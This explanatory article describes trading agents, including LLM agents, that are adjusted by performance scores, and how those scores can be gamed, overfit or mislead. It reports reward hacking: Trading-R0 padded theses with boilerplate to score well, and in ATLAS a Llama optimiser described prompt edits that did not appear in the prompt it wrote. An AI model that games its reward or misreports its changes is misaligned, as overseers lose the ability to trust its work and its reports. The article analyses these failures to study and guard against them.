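# Trading agents steered by a performance score: how the score can be gamed, overfit or mislead, and what safeguards exist

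## What it means to steer a trading agent by a score

A trading agent is a computer program that decides what to buy and sell in a financial market and sends the orders itself. Some follow a few lines of fixed rules, while others use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, and take instructions in plain English. Some builders measure how well the agent has traded and use the result to change how it trades next. The agent's score is any running number that someone computes from its trading record and uses to judge or adjust it. Profit is the obvious choice, but the score can also be a ratio of profit to risk or a rank among rival agents.

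### One week of trading

A simple example is an agent that trades a single stock with $10,000. Each morning it reads the stock's recent prices and the state of its account, then buys some of the stock, which it sells at the close. On Friday evening a second program adds up the week's profit. If the agent made money, the second program lets it stake 10% more of its account the following week, and if it lost money, 10% less. In the first week the agent may stake its whole account, and it does so every day.

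| Day | Return | Account at close | Fall from highest close so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +2% | $10,200 | none |
| Tuesday | −1% | $10,098 | 1.0% |
| Wednesday | +2% | $10,300 | none |
| Thursday | −2% | $10,094 | 2.0% |
| Friday | +1% | $10,195 | 1.0% |

The agent's profit and loss (P&L) for the week was $195. Its return, which is the P&L as a share of the starting money, was 1.95%. Volatility is the standard deviation of the returns, a measure of how widely they scatter around their average. The daily returns averaged 0.4%, with a standard deviation of about 1.8%. Drawdown is the fall in account value from its highest point so far. The largest drawdown of the week was 2.0%, on Thursday.

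The Sharpe ratio puts return and volatility together:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of returns

The risk-free rate is what the money would have earned in something like short-term government debt. Over a single day it is close enough to zero to ignore, so the daily ratio is 0.4 / 1.8, or 0.22. Investors usually quote an annual figure, which is the daily ratio multiplied by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year. That gives 3.5. A fund that sustained this ratio for a decade would be famous, but this agent has traded for only five days.

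The table leaves out trading costs: the broker's commission, the gap between the prices at which one can buy and sell, and any price movement that the order itself causes. If these come to 0.05% of each order, the agent's ten orders of about $10,000 each cost it about $50, a quarter of its profit. A score that ignores costs will favour agents that trade too much. *Agentic Trading*, a survey of LLM trading agents (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), found explicit transaction costs in only 47 of the 80 systems it examined most closely.

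Leverage is the size of an agent's positions relative to its own money. The week was profitable, so the Friday program raises the limit to 1.1 times the account. On Monday the agent can hold $11,214 of stock against its own $10,195, and it borrows the difference. A 2% fall in the stock now costs it 2.2% of the account. After ten profitable weeks the limit would be 2.6 times the account, and the same fall would cost 5.2%. Leverage multiplies the P&L but, apart from interest on the loan, leaves the Sharpe ratio roughly unchanged, because the average return and the standard deviation grow together. The choice of score therefore affects how much the agent borrows. A loop that maximises profit will drift towards borrowing whenever the strategy looks profitable, while a loop that maximises the Sharpe ratio gains nothing by it.

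Nothing in this loop checks why the agent made $195. The Friday program raises the limit whether the agent's rule picks up something real about the stock or the stock just happened to go up that week.

### Reinforcement learning and LLM agents

The Friday program adjusts one number by a crude rule. Reinforcement learning does the same sort of thing far more thoroughly. It is a method of training in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers. The agent's policy is the rule, learned or written, by which it turns what it sees into actions. The reward is a score in a particular job: it is the quantity that the learning algorithm maximises. The algorithm usually looks beyond the next reward to a weighted sum of all the rewards to come,

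r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much later rewards count. It can look like a technical detail, but it isn't one. With daily rewards and γ = 0.9, a dollar lost 21 trading days after the next reward (about a month) weighs only 11 cents in the sum. With γ = 0.99 it weighs 81 cents. A designer who picks 0.9 has built an agent for which next month's losses hardly exist.

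An LLM agent is a language model inside an ordinary program, which feeds the model news, prices and account data, keeps notes for it, and passes its decisions to a broker. Xia and colleagues describe the typical design as a loop of perceiving the market, storing experience, reasoning, trading and learning from the outcome. "Learning" here need not involve any retraining. The surrounding program can simply write last week's result into the text that the model reads this week. (The next section takes up the different routes by which a score reaches an agent's behaviour.)

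### Gamed, overfit or misleading

The owner of the $10,000 wants, roughly, to make money at a bearable risk, next year as well as last week. Nobody can measure that on a Friday evening, so the score serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. It can fail in three ways.

- It can be **gamed**, meaning that the score goes up in a way that does not serve the goal. Example: the score counts only closed trades, so an agent that sells every winner and never sells a loser shows an unbroken run of gains.
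- It can be **overfit**, meaning that the agent fits accidents of past data that will not recur. Example: someone tunes the agent on last year's prices, and it ends up buying one stock every Thursday because that stock happened to do well on Thursdays last year.
- It can be **misleading**, meaning honest but too noisy to mean anything. Example: an agent that bets on a rise or a fall by tossing a fair coin each morning will be right on at least four days out of five in nearly one week in five.

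An algorithm can game a score without intending to cheat. If it tries variations and keeps whatever scores higher, it will arrive at the closed-trades trick. When the score is the reward of a learning algorithm, this is usually called reward hacking.

These three problems need different fixes. A longer record will expose the coin-tosser, and testing the Thursday rule on prices that nobody used in the tuning will expose it too. But more data won't expose the closed-trades trick as long as the score stays the same, and a longer record will only look more impressive. Gaming requires a change to the score or a check from outside it, such as counting the open positions. One agent can have all three problems at once, so fixing the noise may only make the score a more precise measure of the wrong thing.

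The general principle behind gaming is Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to break down once the authorities rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Profit on closed trades, for example, is probably a tolerable sign of skill when nobody judges traders by it. Once it is used to allocate capital, capital will increasingly go to traders who keep their losing trades open. The law also fits overfitting in a looser sense, since tuning an agent to a past record makes that record a worse guide to its future performance. It has little to do with noise, which makes a five-day Sharpe ratio a poor guide whether or not anyone acts on it.

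### Who uses trading agents in late 2026

Agents that place trades became a standard offering for retail customers during 2026. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the US brokerage Public began rolling out its Agents feature on 31 March, Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May, the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced Coinbase for Agents on 11 June, and SoFi launched Composer in late June. Robinhood's first version required some technical skill, because customers had to connect an outside agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that links AI systems to other software. In late September, Robinhood added an agent to its own app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would get access, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models.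 On 21 October, Interactive Brokers launched a service that lets eligible clients authorise a connected AI to submit orders without the clients approving each one.

More than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened agent accounts by late September, according to Roberts, but the accounts held little money. A month later, the company told investors that they held over $250 million, compared with nearly $400 billion on the whole platform, according to the transcript in 智通财经's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about 0.06% of the platform's assets, or roughly $1,700 per account. Roberts also reports nearly 30 million agent transactions a day, or around 200 per account, most of which are presumably requests for data rather than orders.

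Some large firms instead block agents. Morgan Stanley decided to keep third-party agents off its platforms, and Charles Schwab's chief executive receives a daily report on the agents' access attempts that his firm has blocked, according to Mediafax's *Marile bănci din SUA blochează accesul agenților AI la conturile clienților*, which draws on Reuters.

Some people build their own trading agents rather than use one offered by a brokerage. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a computational hydrologist who had never traded describes building a system that bets on prediction markets around the clock without supervision. The commentary also cites an estimate from the analytics platform LayerHub that AI agents operate more than 30% of the wallets on the prediction market Polymarket. Nobody has a reliable count of home-made agents, and the hydrologist complains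 that regulators survey banks but not hobbyists.

Institutions are more reserved. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported for the trade publication Risk.net in November that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in that forecast, but in *AI could shrink trader roles*, also from Risk.net, markets heads at DekaBank and BNPP AM identify hedging, the management of risk positions and bond markets as well suited to automation. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise scepticism about what banks report of their own adoption, since there is no clear definition of the term and no agreed way to measure the return on investment.

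Institutions already use algorithms to trade, and the CNA commentary cites an estimate that algorithms account for 70% to 80% of spot currency trading. But the traders think an agent that takes over the judgement as well as the execution is still a long way off.

### Which of them adjust themselves by a score

Very few of the products above are known to change their instructions or models in response to past profit. Robinhood and Interactive Brokers both describe agents that follow instructions. An Interactive Brokers client might tell the AI to trim any holding above 10% of the portfolio back to 8% each morning, and a Robinhood customer might tell it to buy $100 of a stock whenever the price drops 2% in a day. Neither company describes a way for past profit to rewrite the instruction or retrain the model. Sources differ on whether Robinhood's agents can run continuously yet. Roberts describes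 "Loops", which let an agent trade on a schedule or overnight, as part of the September launch, but Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, marks the feature as coming soon. It is unclear from published accounts whether the Public, SoFi and Coinbase tools adapt to past profit, though NerdWallet's *5 Brokerage Features We’re Excited for in 2027* also describes Public's agents as automating strategies that a customer sets up by prompt. The hydrologist's system sizes its bets by the Kelly criterion, a formula that sets each stake as a fraction of current capital according to the estimated edge. Its stakes therefore grow in dollars after a profit, but the commentary does not describe past results changing the rule.

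Agents that learn from their results are easier to find in research. Xia and colleagues classify one system, FinAgent, as adapting through market feedback placed in the model's context, and another, TradingAgents, as updating its memory from feedback. Their 80 core systems are not necessarily all steered by a score, however. To qualify, a system had to produce tradable actions and have them evaluated in a backtest (a simulated run on past data), a simulation, a benchmark or live trading, but the agent did not have to change in response to the results.

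Retail trading agents are also steered by a score, but the customer is the one who acts on it. Robinhood (2026) advertised a live P&L display at launch and suggested that an active trader could backtest a strategy of buying after sharp falls, then deploy it. A customer who does this, and switches to another strategy after a bad fortnight, is doing by hand what the Friday program does.

The customer can also hand that job to the agent. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the customer's positions, balances and full order history, which is all it needs to compute its own score. The customer could then get it to adjust its trading to that score with a one-sentence instruction to review each week's trades and do less of whatever lost money. Robinhood states that it does not supervise, monitor or audit these agents, so probably no one knows how many already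 run this way.

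## Three ways a score changes an agent's behaviour

A score can change a trading agent's behaviour by altering its model, its instructions or the amount of money it controls. Training on the score changes the language model's internal numbers, whereas a customer who tells the agent to do less of whatever lost money changes only the text the model reads. Xia and colleagues use finer categories for how trading agents adapt (in-context learning, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, coordination among agents and self-evolution), but for a score it is more useful to group the methods by what they alter.

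### Training

In the late 1990s, John Moody and Matthew Saffell developed the idea of training a trading program directly on its Sharpe ratio, and they set it out in *Learning to Trade via Direct Reinforcement* (2001). The usual approach was to train a program to forecast prices and use a separate rule to turn the forecast into a trade. Moody and Saffell skipped the forecast and adjusted the trading rule itself.

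The difficulty is that a Sharpe ratio belongs to a whole record, while a learning program needs to know what today's trade contributed. Their answer was the differential Sharpe ratio, which measures how far one new return moves a running Sharpe ratio. The program keeps two running averages, A for returns and B for squared returns, and updates both after each period:

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ + η(Rₜ − Aₜ₋₁)

Bₜ = Bₜ₋₁ + η(Rₜ² − Bₜ₋₁)

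Here Rₜ is the latest return and η is a small number that fixes how quickly old returns fade. The reward for the period is

Dₜ = [Bₜ₋₁(Rₜ − Aₜ₋₁) − ½Aₜ₋₁(Rₜ² − Bₜ₋₁)] / (Bₜ₋₁ − Aₜ₋₁²)^(3/2)

The program then calculates how a small change in each parameter θ would have changed Dₜ, and moves each parameter a short step in the direction that raises Dₜ: θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + ρ·dDₜ/dθ, where ρ scales the step.

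The agent with $10,000 from the previous section finished its week with A = 0.4 and B = 2.8, counting returns in percent. If it gains 2% the next Monday, its reward is 0.99. If it loses 2%, the reward is −1.62, so a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. A flat day earns −0.13. The reward peaks at 2.15 for a gain of 7% and falls for larger gains, because the Sharpe ratio counts a very large gain as volatility. A gain of 14% earns −0.13, the same as a flat day. Moody and Saffell also built a version that penalises only downward moves.

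This method needs a formula that links the program's parameters to its return. No such formula links the wording of an essay to a return, so LLM training works by sampling instead. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and the training makes the better-scored answers likelier. A widely used recipe is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, applied it to stocks. (Trade-R1, a different system with a confusingly similar name, comes up later.)

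Trading-R1 starts from Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters. It takes a dossier on one stock on one date, containing prices, technical indicators, company accounts, news, analysts' ratings and economic data. It then writes an investment thesis that ends in one of five decisions, from strong sell to strong buy.

Xiao and colleagues score each decision against a right answer computed from later prices. They smooth the stock's price, take its return over the next 3, 7 and 15 days, divide each return by its recent volatility, and combine the three with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. They then rank all the days for that stock by the result and label the top 15% strong buys, the next 32% buys, the next 38% holds, the next 12% sells and the bottom 3% strong sells. Because they compare each day only with other days for the same stock, they would label 47% of days as buys or strong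 buys even if the stock fell throughout.

The text describes these as future returns, but the published pseudocode subtracts an earlier price from the current one, which gives past returns. This may be only an error in the write-up, but if the training code does the same, the model was rewarded for naming a trend it could already see in its dossier.

A table of fixed values then turns the decision and the right answer into a reward:

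| Model's decision | Truth: strong sell | Sell | Hold | Buy | Strong buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sell | 1.00 | 0.75 | −1.25 | −2.00 | −2.25 |
| Sell | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.75 | −1.50 | −2.00 |
| Hold | −1.50 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| Buy | −1.75 | −1.25 | −0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Strong buy | −2.00 | −1.50 | −1.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Suppose that the right answer is buy, and that the model's four sampled theses end in buy, strong buy, hold and sell. Their rewards r are 1.00, 0.75, −1.00 and −1.50. GRPO gives each answer i an advantage, which is its reward measured against the rest of the group:

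Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The advantages come to 1.10, 0.87, −0.75 and −1.21. Training then raises the probability of every word in the first two theses and lowers it for the other two, so even a sound paragraph becomes less likely if its thesis ended in "sell". To limit the change, the algorithm ignores any further gain once a word's probability has moved beyond a set ratio, and it penalises drift from the model as it stood before this stage. If all four theses had ended in the same decision, the model would have learned nothing from the decision reward, because only differences within the group count.

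The hold row penalises mistaken holds so that a model cannot score well by always answering "hold". Without those penalties, that strategy would average 0.38 on these labels, more than any other constant answer. With them, it averages −0.33. The best constant answer is now "buy", which almost breaks even at −0.06.

The table is also asymmetric, but the published account leaves it unclear which error was penalised most in training. Xiao and colleagues write that false bullish calls are penalised about 12% more, because markets fall faster than they rise. But in the printed table, which has the model's decisions in the rows, the heaviest penalty (−2.25) is for a strong sell before a rise. Swapping the rows and columns makes the asymmetry match the text, but the hold penalties then no longer match. Always holding and always buying would also score about the same, at roughly −0.18.

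Trading-R0, an abandoned first version, scored each decision using e, the stock's return minus the market's. When e was within δ of zero, a hold earned b(1 − |e|/δ), which fell from b when the stock matched the market to nothing at the edge of this neutral band. Outside the band, a hold received a penalty. Trading-R0 also subtracted a trading cost from the score for every correct call other than "hold", which the later table does not do.

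Trading-R0 failed for another reason. Its reward mixed market results with points for a well-organised thesis, and the model swung between the two during training. It learned to hack the reward by filling sections with boilerplate and padding, sometimes producing clean headings and balanced sections even when the analysis was nonsensical or missing. Xiao and colleagues responded by training the model first on structure, then on evidence, then on decisions. Each stage begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written examples, and continues with GRPO.

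In a three-month backtest on five large stocks and one index fund, the finished model, which combines supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in stages, had an average return of 5.0%. The version with only supervised fine-tuning averaged 1.8%, the version with only reinforcement learning 1.5%, and GPT-4.1, which had no special training, 3.2%. But three months is a short test, and the test months (June to August 2024) fall within the period the training data came from, though Xiao and colleagues say they held those months out.

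### Text

Alpha Arena, a live contest among language models, simply includes each model's Sharpe ratio in its prompt. A more ambitious method has a second model rewrite the agent's instructions in the light of the score. Papadakis, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, call their version Adaptive-OPRO, after an earlier technique named Optimization by PROmpting. It works in a weekly cycle:

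1. The agent trades one stock for five trading days under its current instructions.
2. A program converts the return over those days into a score of 50 + 250 × return, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100. A loss of 20% scores 0, no change scores 50, and a gain of 20% scores 100.
3. An optimiser, which is another copy of the same language model, receives the earlier versions of the instructions with their scores. It writes a diagnosis, a revised version, a list of its changes and a note on what it expects them to do.
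4. A check confirms that the revision has kept every slot for incoming data and the required order format. If it has, the agent uses the new instructions from then on.

The optimiser can change how the agent reasons about the market, but not what it sees or what kinds of order it can place. This guards against a common accident in which an edited prompt produces orders that the software can't read. The check in step 4 covers only format, so nothing tests whether the new instructions trade better before the agent starts using them. Each version then runs for one week before the next rewrite. Risk does not enter the score. The 1.95% weekly gain from the previous section would score 54.9, and a loss of the same size would score 45.1.

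Papadakis and colleagues compared this with a fixed prompt that experts had refined by hand and with weekly reflection. In weekly reflection, a model writes a paragraph of commentary on recent trades, which the agent reads alongside its unchanged instructions. They ran seven language models (counting Claude Sonnet 4 twice, with and without extended thinking) three times each in a simulator, on three stocks from 28 April to 28 June 2025. The table gives the return averaged over the seven models.

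| Stock | Fixed prompt | Weekly reflection | Adaptive-OPRO | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly (volatile, falling) | −5.8% | −6.2% | +1.3% | −8.6% |
| ExxonMobil (sideways) | −2.4% | −3.0% | −0.1% | +1.1% |
| Nvidia (rising) | +24.7% | +23.5% | +29.9% | +41.3% |

Adaptive-OPRO had a higher average return than the fixed prompt in 17 of the 21 pairings of model and stock. Reflection beat the fixed prompt in 10 of 21, as one would expect if it had no effect. Adaptive-OPRO's largest gains came on the falling stock, where the return rose from −6.1% to +9.0% for OpenAI's o3 and from −1.3% to +9.1% for the smaller o4-mini. Adding daily reflection to Adaptive-OPRO lowered the average return in 11 of 15 cases.

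So rewriting the instructions helped. It is less clear whether the score did, because none of the strategies had the optimiser rewrite the prompt with scrambled scores or with none, and rewriting alone might improve a prompt. On Nvidia, the average agent under every method earned less than it would have by buying on the first day and holding. The Llama model that made 42% under Adaptive-OPRO did roughly that, with one or two trades. The three repetitions all used the same two months of prices, so they show how much the language models vary but not how the method would perform in a different two months. The simulator also left out slippage, the gap between the price an agent expects and the price it gets.

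Reflection did worst with the models that had traded best under the fixed prompt. On Eli Lilly stock, the correlation between a model's return under that prompt and its improvement under reflection was −0.78. Papadakis and colleagues conclude that commentary disrupts good policies. With seven models, the correlation could also be regression to the mean, since a model that was lucky under the fixed prompt would probably do worse on another run even without reflection.

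*An Adaptive Multi-Agent Bitcoin Trading System* (Singhi, 2025) uses only verbal feedback. Its Quants agent reads price indicators and blockchain activity, its Signals agent reads news and sentiment, and its Decision agent combines their views. Each agent chooses its own split between Bitcoin and cash, and the benchmark is a portfolio split equally between the two.

The daily feedback comes from a language model, which receives each agent's reasoning, the market's move and the agent's results. It is instructed to judge whether the reasoning was sound, not just whether the day was profitable, and not to recommend a specific split. On 4 November 2024, the Decision agent held 40% in Bitcoin, which rose 2.24%. The model's critique was that the agent had given too little weight to good news. The next day, when fresh news was also favourable, the agent raised its Bitcoin holding to 55%, partly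 in response to this feedback on a single profitable day.

A program generates the weekly feedback without a language model. It computes each agent's return, its Sharpe ratio and how often it beat the benchmark, grades each as mild, strong or exceptional in either direction, and looks up a prewritten sentence for each grade. These sentences go into every prompt for the following week. One message, in November 2024, told the Quants agent that it had beaten the benchmark almost every day and should avoid unnecessary changes. The same message called its returns a severe underperformance and advised a redesign.

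Between July 2024 and April 2025, adding weekly messages to the daily ones raised the Signals agent's total return from 21.1% to 23.9% and the Decision agent's from 11.5% to 14.5%, but lowered the Quants agent's from 21.1% to 6.7%. The benchmark returned 18.3%. The abstract attributes a 31% improvement to weekly feedback, but that figure is roughly the Signals agent's relative margin over the benchmark. The agent's return was only 13% higher with weekly feedback than without it. No version ran without any feedback, so the effect of the daily messages is unknown.

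Singhi argues that the Signals agent could use the messages because it works with language, while the Quants agent works with numbers and was largely unaffected. But the Quants agent's return fell by 14 points. Either the messages made its trading worse, or the system's results vary that much from run to run by chance, in which case the Signals agent's 2.8-point gain is very weak evidence that the messages helped.

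### Allocation

A score can also leave every agent as it is and move the money. The standard method is multiplicative weights, which computer scientists developed for combining the advice of several experts. In the version that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, each agent i holds a share wᵢ of the capital and receives a score gᵢ between 0 and 1 at the end of each round. The new share is

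wᵢ × exp(ηgᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ exp(ηgⱼ)

The sum in the denominator makes the shares add up to one, and η sets how much each round counts. For example, suppose three agents have $10,000 each, and each agent's score is the ATLAS formula divided by 100.

| Agent | Week's return | Score | New share, η = 0.41 | New share, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4% | 0.60 | 34.9% | 49.1% |
| B | 0% | 0.50 | 33.5% | 32.9% |
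| C | −6% | 0.35 | 31.5% | 18.0% |

The method is attractive because a theorem limits its regret, the gap between the total score of the best single agent in hindsight and that of the mixture. With N agents and T rounds, regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8, whatever the market does. The best choice of η lowers this bound to √(T ln N / 2). Because the bound grows more slowly than T, the average gap per round shrinks towards zero. In the long run, the mixture's average score nearly matches the best agent's, even though no one knew in advance which agent that would be.

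However, the guarantee becomes useful only over a very long period. For three agents and 52 weekly rounds, the best η is 0.41 and the bound is 5.3, or 0.10 per week. On this scoring scale, 0.10 is a return of about 4 percentage points a week. Cutting the guaranteed maximum gap to 0.1 points a week would take about 88,000 weeks, or 1,700 years. These are worst-case figures, and the actual gap would usually be far smaller, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing over any period that an investor cares about. An η of 0.41 also barely reallocates anything. If each agent had kept its own winnings and losses, the shares after one week would have been 34.9%, 33.6% and 31.5%. A designer who wants a visible response needs an η of around 4, which raises the guaranteed maximum gap to 20 points a week.

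Even over 1,700 years, the theorem would not show that the best agent has any skill. If all three agents trade on coin tosses, one of them will still have the best record, and the mixture will follow it as closely as it would follow a skilled one. The best agent may also have lost money, in which case nearly matching it would still mean a loss.

The theorem also doesn't assume or show that the agents ignore the scoring. It applies to the returns they produce, whatever their reasons for trading. Suppose that agent C can see its share fall to 18% and doubles its risk to win the money back. The bound still holds for the returns that follow, but the best agent in hindsight is now the best of three agents that were all trading for a larger share. The bound doesn't cover what they would have earned if nobody had been ranking them.

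ContestTrade, a system published in 2025, applies this kind of competition to LLM agents. One team of agents condenses market data into short texts, and a second team researches and proposes trades. Within each team, the system continually scores and ranks the agents by market results and uses only the top performers' output. This rule is harsher than multiplicative weights, under which a losing agent keeps a share and can recover. The regret theorem does not apply to rules that simply back the current leader, because such a rule can be wrong every time in a market where the leader keeps changing.

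Voting weight can also shift inside a prompt. After reading the critique of 4 November, the Decision agent in the Bitcoin system gave 65% of the weight to the Signals agent's view. The model chose that figure itself, without a formula.

### Speed, reversal and inspection

A score can change an agent's next order through allocation or text. Training is slower, partly because it has to wait for later prices. Trading-R1's training labels depend on prices up to 15 days after each decision, so the decision can't be used for training until those prices are known. The training run then needs a server with eight high-end processors.

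Changes to allocation are the easiest to undo, because someone can reset the shares to last month's figures, though this incurs some trading costs. Instructions are nearly as easy to restore if someone has kept the old version. In ATLAS, however, the agent also carries its conversation history forward, which would still contain weeks of reasoning produced under the discarded instructions, so a clean reversal means starting a new conversation. In the Bitcoin system, each weekly message lasts only until the next one replaces it. A trained model can go back to a saved earlier copy, but that discards everything it has learned since, and there is no dependable way to remove one bad lesson and keep the rest.

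Reallocation and rewritten instructions differ more in the evidence they leave. A reallocation leaves a few numbers that anyone can recompute from the trading record, provided the agents can't edit that record, but the numbers don't show why agent A did well. Rewritten instructions look easier to audit than they are because they are in plain English. Papadakis and colleagues found that the Llama model often reported edits that did not appear in the prompt it had written, so an auditor has to compare the versions instead of relying on the optimiser's summary. Even an accurate comparison does not show which changed sentence altered the orders.

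Training produces a log of rewards and changes several billion model weights that nobody can interpret. Trading-R1 writes a thesis for each decision, but its theses are weak evidence of how it decides. Xiao and colleagues made its first training examples by taking recommendations from OpenAI models that hide their reasoning and having other models construct a plausible argument for each one afterwards. The evidence reward then gives credit for an opinion of 15 to 90 words followed by a quotation and a source. The published formula detects these by their formatting and has no term for whether the quotation is real.

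## Why short feedback windows mostly reward luck

The feedback window is the period of trading that a program scores before the score is used to change the agent. ATLAS uses a window of five trading days, and the Bitcoin system sends its agents a critique after every day. Ordinary statistics show that a few days of results reveal very little about how well an agent trades.

### How long a record must be

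A Sharpe ratio computed from a trading record is only an estimate of the agent's true ratio, the one it would average over an endless run of similar markets. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived the typical gap between the two, known as the standard error. If the returns are independent of one another and follow a bell curve, it is approximately

standard error = √[(1 + ½SR²) / n]

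where n is the number of returns and SR is the Sharpe ratio per period (per day, for daily returns). The agent with $10,000 had a daily ratio of 0.22 after five days, with a standard error of 0.45. In annual terms, that is 3.5 with a standard error of 7.2. The true ratio can easily lie two standard errors from the estimate, so the week is compatible with anything from a ruinous −11 to an absurd 18.

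Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives the t-statistic, which measures how hard a result is to explain by luck. For a small SR it is close to SR × √n. The annual ratio is the daily one times √252, and n days make n/252 years, so the 252s cancel:

t ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √years

Lo's formula is rough for very short records, but *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond* (Benhamou, 2018) gives the exact link between the Sharpe ratio and Student's t distribution. The $10,000 agent's week has a t-statistic of 0.49, and an agent with no edge would do at least as well in about one week in three. Researchers usually want a t-statistic of at least 2, which luck alone produces about one time in 40.

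| True annual Sharpe ratio | Record needed for an expected t of 2 | Expected t after 17 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 0.11 |
| 1 | 4 years | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1 year | 0.43 |
| 3 | 5 months | 0.65 |
| 10 | 15 days | 2.2 |

The last column uses 17 days because that was the length of the first Alpha Arena contest, described below. An agent with a true ratio of 1 has an expected t of 2 after four years, so half of such agents would still fall below 2. It would take about eight years for four out of five to exceed it. The US stock market had a Sharpe ratio of about 1 from 2011 to 2020, but *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 1.64 for those ten years.

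Measuring returns more often hardly helps to distinguish skill from luck. An agent that records its return every two minutes collects thousands of returns in a few days, but the Sharpe ratio per interval is correspondingly smaller, so the t-statistic stays the same.

Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, turned the question round and asked how long a record must be before an observed ratio is convincing. Their minimum track record length, counted in periods, is

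MinTRL = 1 + [1 − γ₃SR + ¼(γ₄ − 1)SR²] × [Z / (SR − SR*)]²

Here SR* is the ratio to beat, which is zero for an agent with no skill, and Z sets the confidence (1.645 for 95%). The first bracket corrects for returns that don't follow a bell curve. The skewness γ₃ is negative when the extreme returns are mostly losses. The kurtosis γ₄ is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme returns are common.

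*The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) gives the minimum record needed to show skill with 95% confidence. For an observed annual ratio of 1, it is 2.71 years of daily returns or 2.90 years of monthly returns. This is less than four years because 95% confidence here requires a t of only 1.645. If an agent's observed ratio is 2, it takes 2.73 years of daily returns to show that its true ratio is above 1. The $10,000 agent would need 58 trading days of equally good results to show any skill at all, but the Friday program waits for only five.

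When a strategy has occasional large losses, it takes a longer track record to distinguish skill from luck. López de Prado describes a fund with an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1.59 over two years of monthly returns, with a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2. The probability that its true Sharpe ratio is above zero is 91%, compared with 98% for a fund with the same ratio and normally distributed returns. A third year at the same ratio would raise the first fund's probability to 95%.

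These figures assume that one return does not predict the next. When gains tend to follow gains, multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 overstates the annual one, and Lo warned against using that conversion as a general rule. Many people also report a Sharpe ratio without its statistical significance. In *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) call inference from Sharpe ratios "routinely flawed" and list this error first.

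### Alpha Arena's first season

Alpha Arena is a series of public contests in which language models trade real money. The research company Nof1 ran the first season for 17 days from 18 October 2025 and describes its design in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Six models started with $10,000 each and traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin, Ether and XRP. These contracts track an asset's price and let a trader bet on a rise or a fall with borrowed money.

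Every two to three minutes, a program sent each model the same instructions, along with recent prices, trading volumes, technical indicators and the state of its account. The models received no news. A model could open a position in either direction, hold it or close it. It also had to state a profit target, a stop-loss (the price at which to cut a loss), a condition that would invalidate its plan, and its confidence.

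Nof1 instructed the models to maximise profit, but also included each model's own Sharpe ratio in its prompts to discourage risky behaviour. The models had no access to their earlier decisions apart from the positions still open, so the Sharpe ratio and total return were almost the only information they had about their trading so far.

The returns below come from Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), and the balances follow from them.

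| Model | Return | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.32% | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.89% | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.81% | $6,919 |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | $5,470 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.71% | $4,329 |
| GPT-5 | −62.66% | $3,734 |

Together the models lost 28% of their money. Qwen made 43 trades during the season, while Gemini made 238 and paid fees on all of them. News coverage treated the result as a ranking of ability, as in Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*.

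Around 27 October, a week before the end, the two leaders, Qwen and DeepSeek, had both more than doubled their money, according to the blog post *Zero alpha* (2025). The market then turned, and an owner who had moved money to them that day would have lost at least 38% with Qwen and 47% with DeepSeek by the close.

The post also reports a simulation of random trading in the same assets, with similar leverage and frequency. About 10% of the random runs did as well as the leader had by late October. If a single random trader has about a 10% chance of doing that well, the chance that at least one of six independent random traders would is nearly half.

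The six accounts also do not provide six independent tests, because they all traded the same coins in the same 17 days. *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (2026) has the same problem, since it tests groups of 30 strategies on a single 91-day window. The paper reports p-values of 0.0000 in favour of its method, but warns that they are too low because the strategies shared one market, and its main test uses the combined portfolio. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from a single 91-day record has a standard error of about 2.

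Nof1 wrote during the contest that early successes might be luck, and it listed prompt bias, small samples and the short period among the contest's flaws. Rankings had varied between its test runs. It put more weight on behaviour that had persisted across those runs, such as Claude rarely betting that prices would fall and Qwen taking the largest positions.

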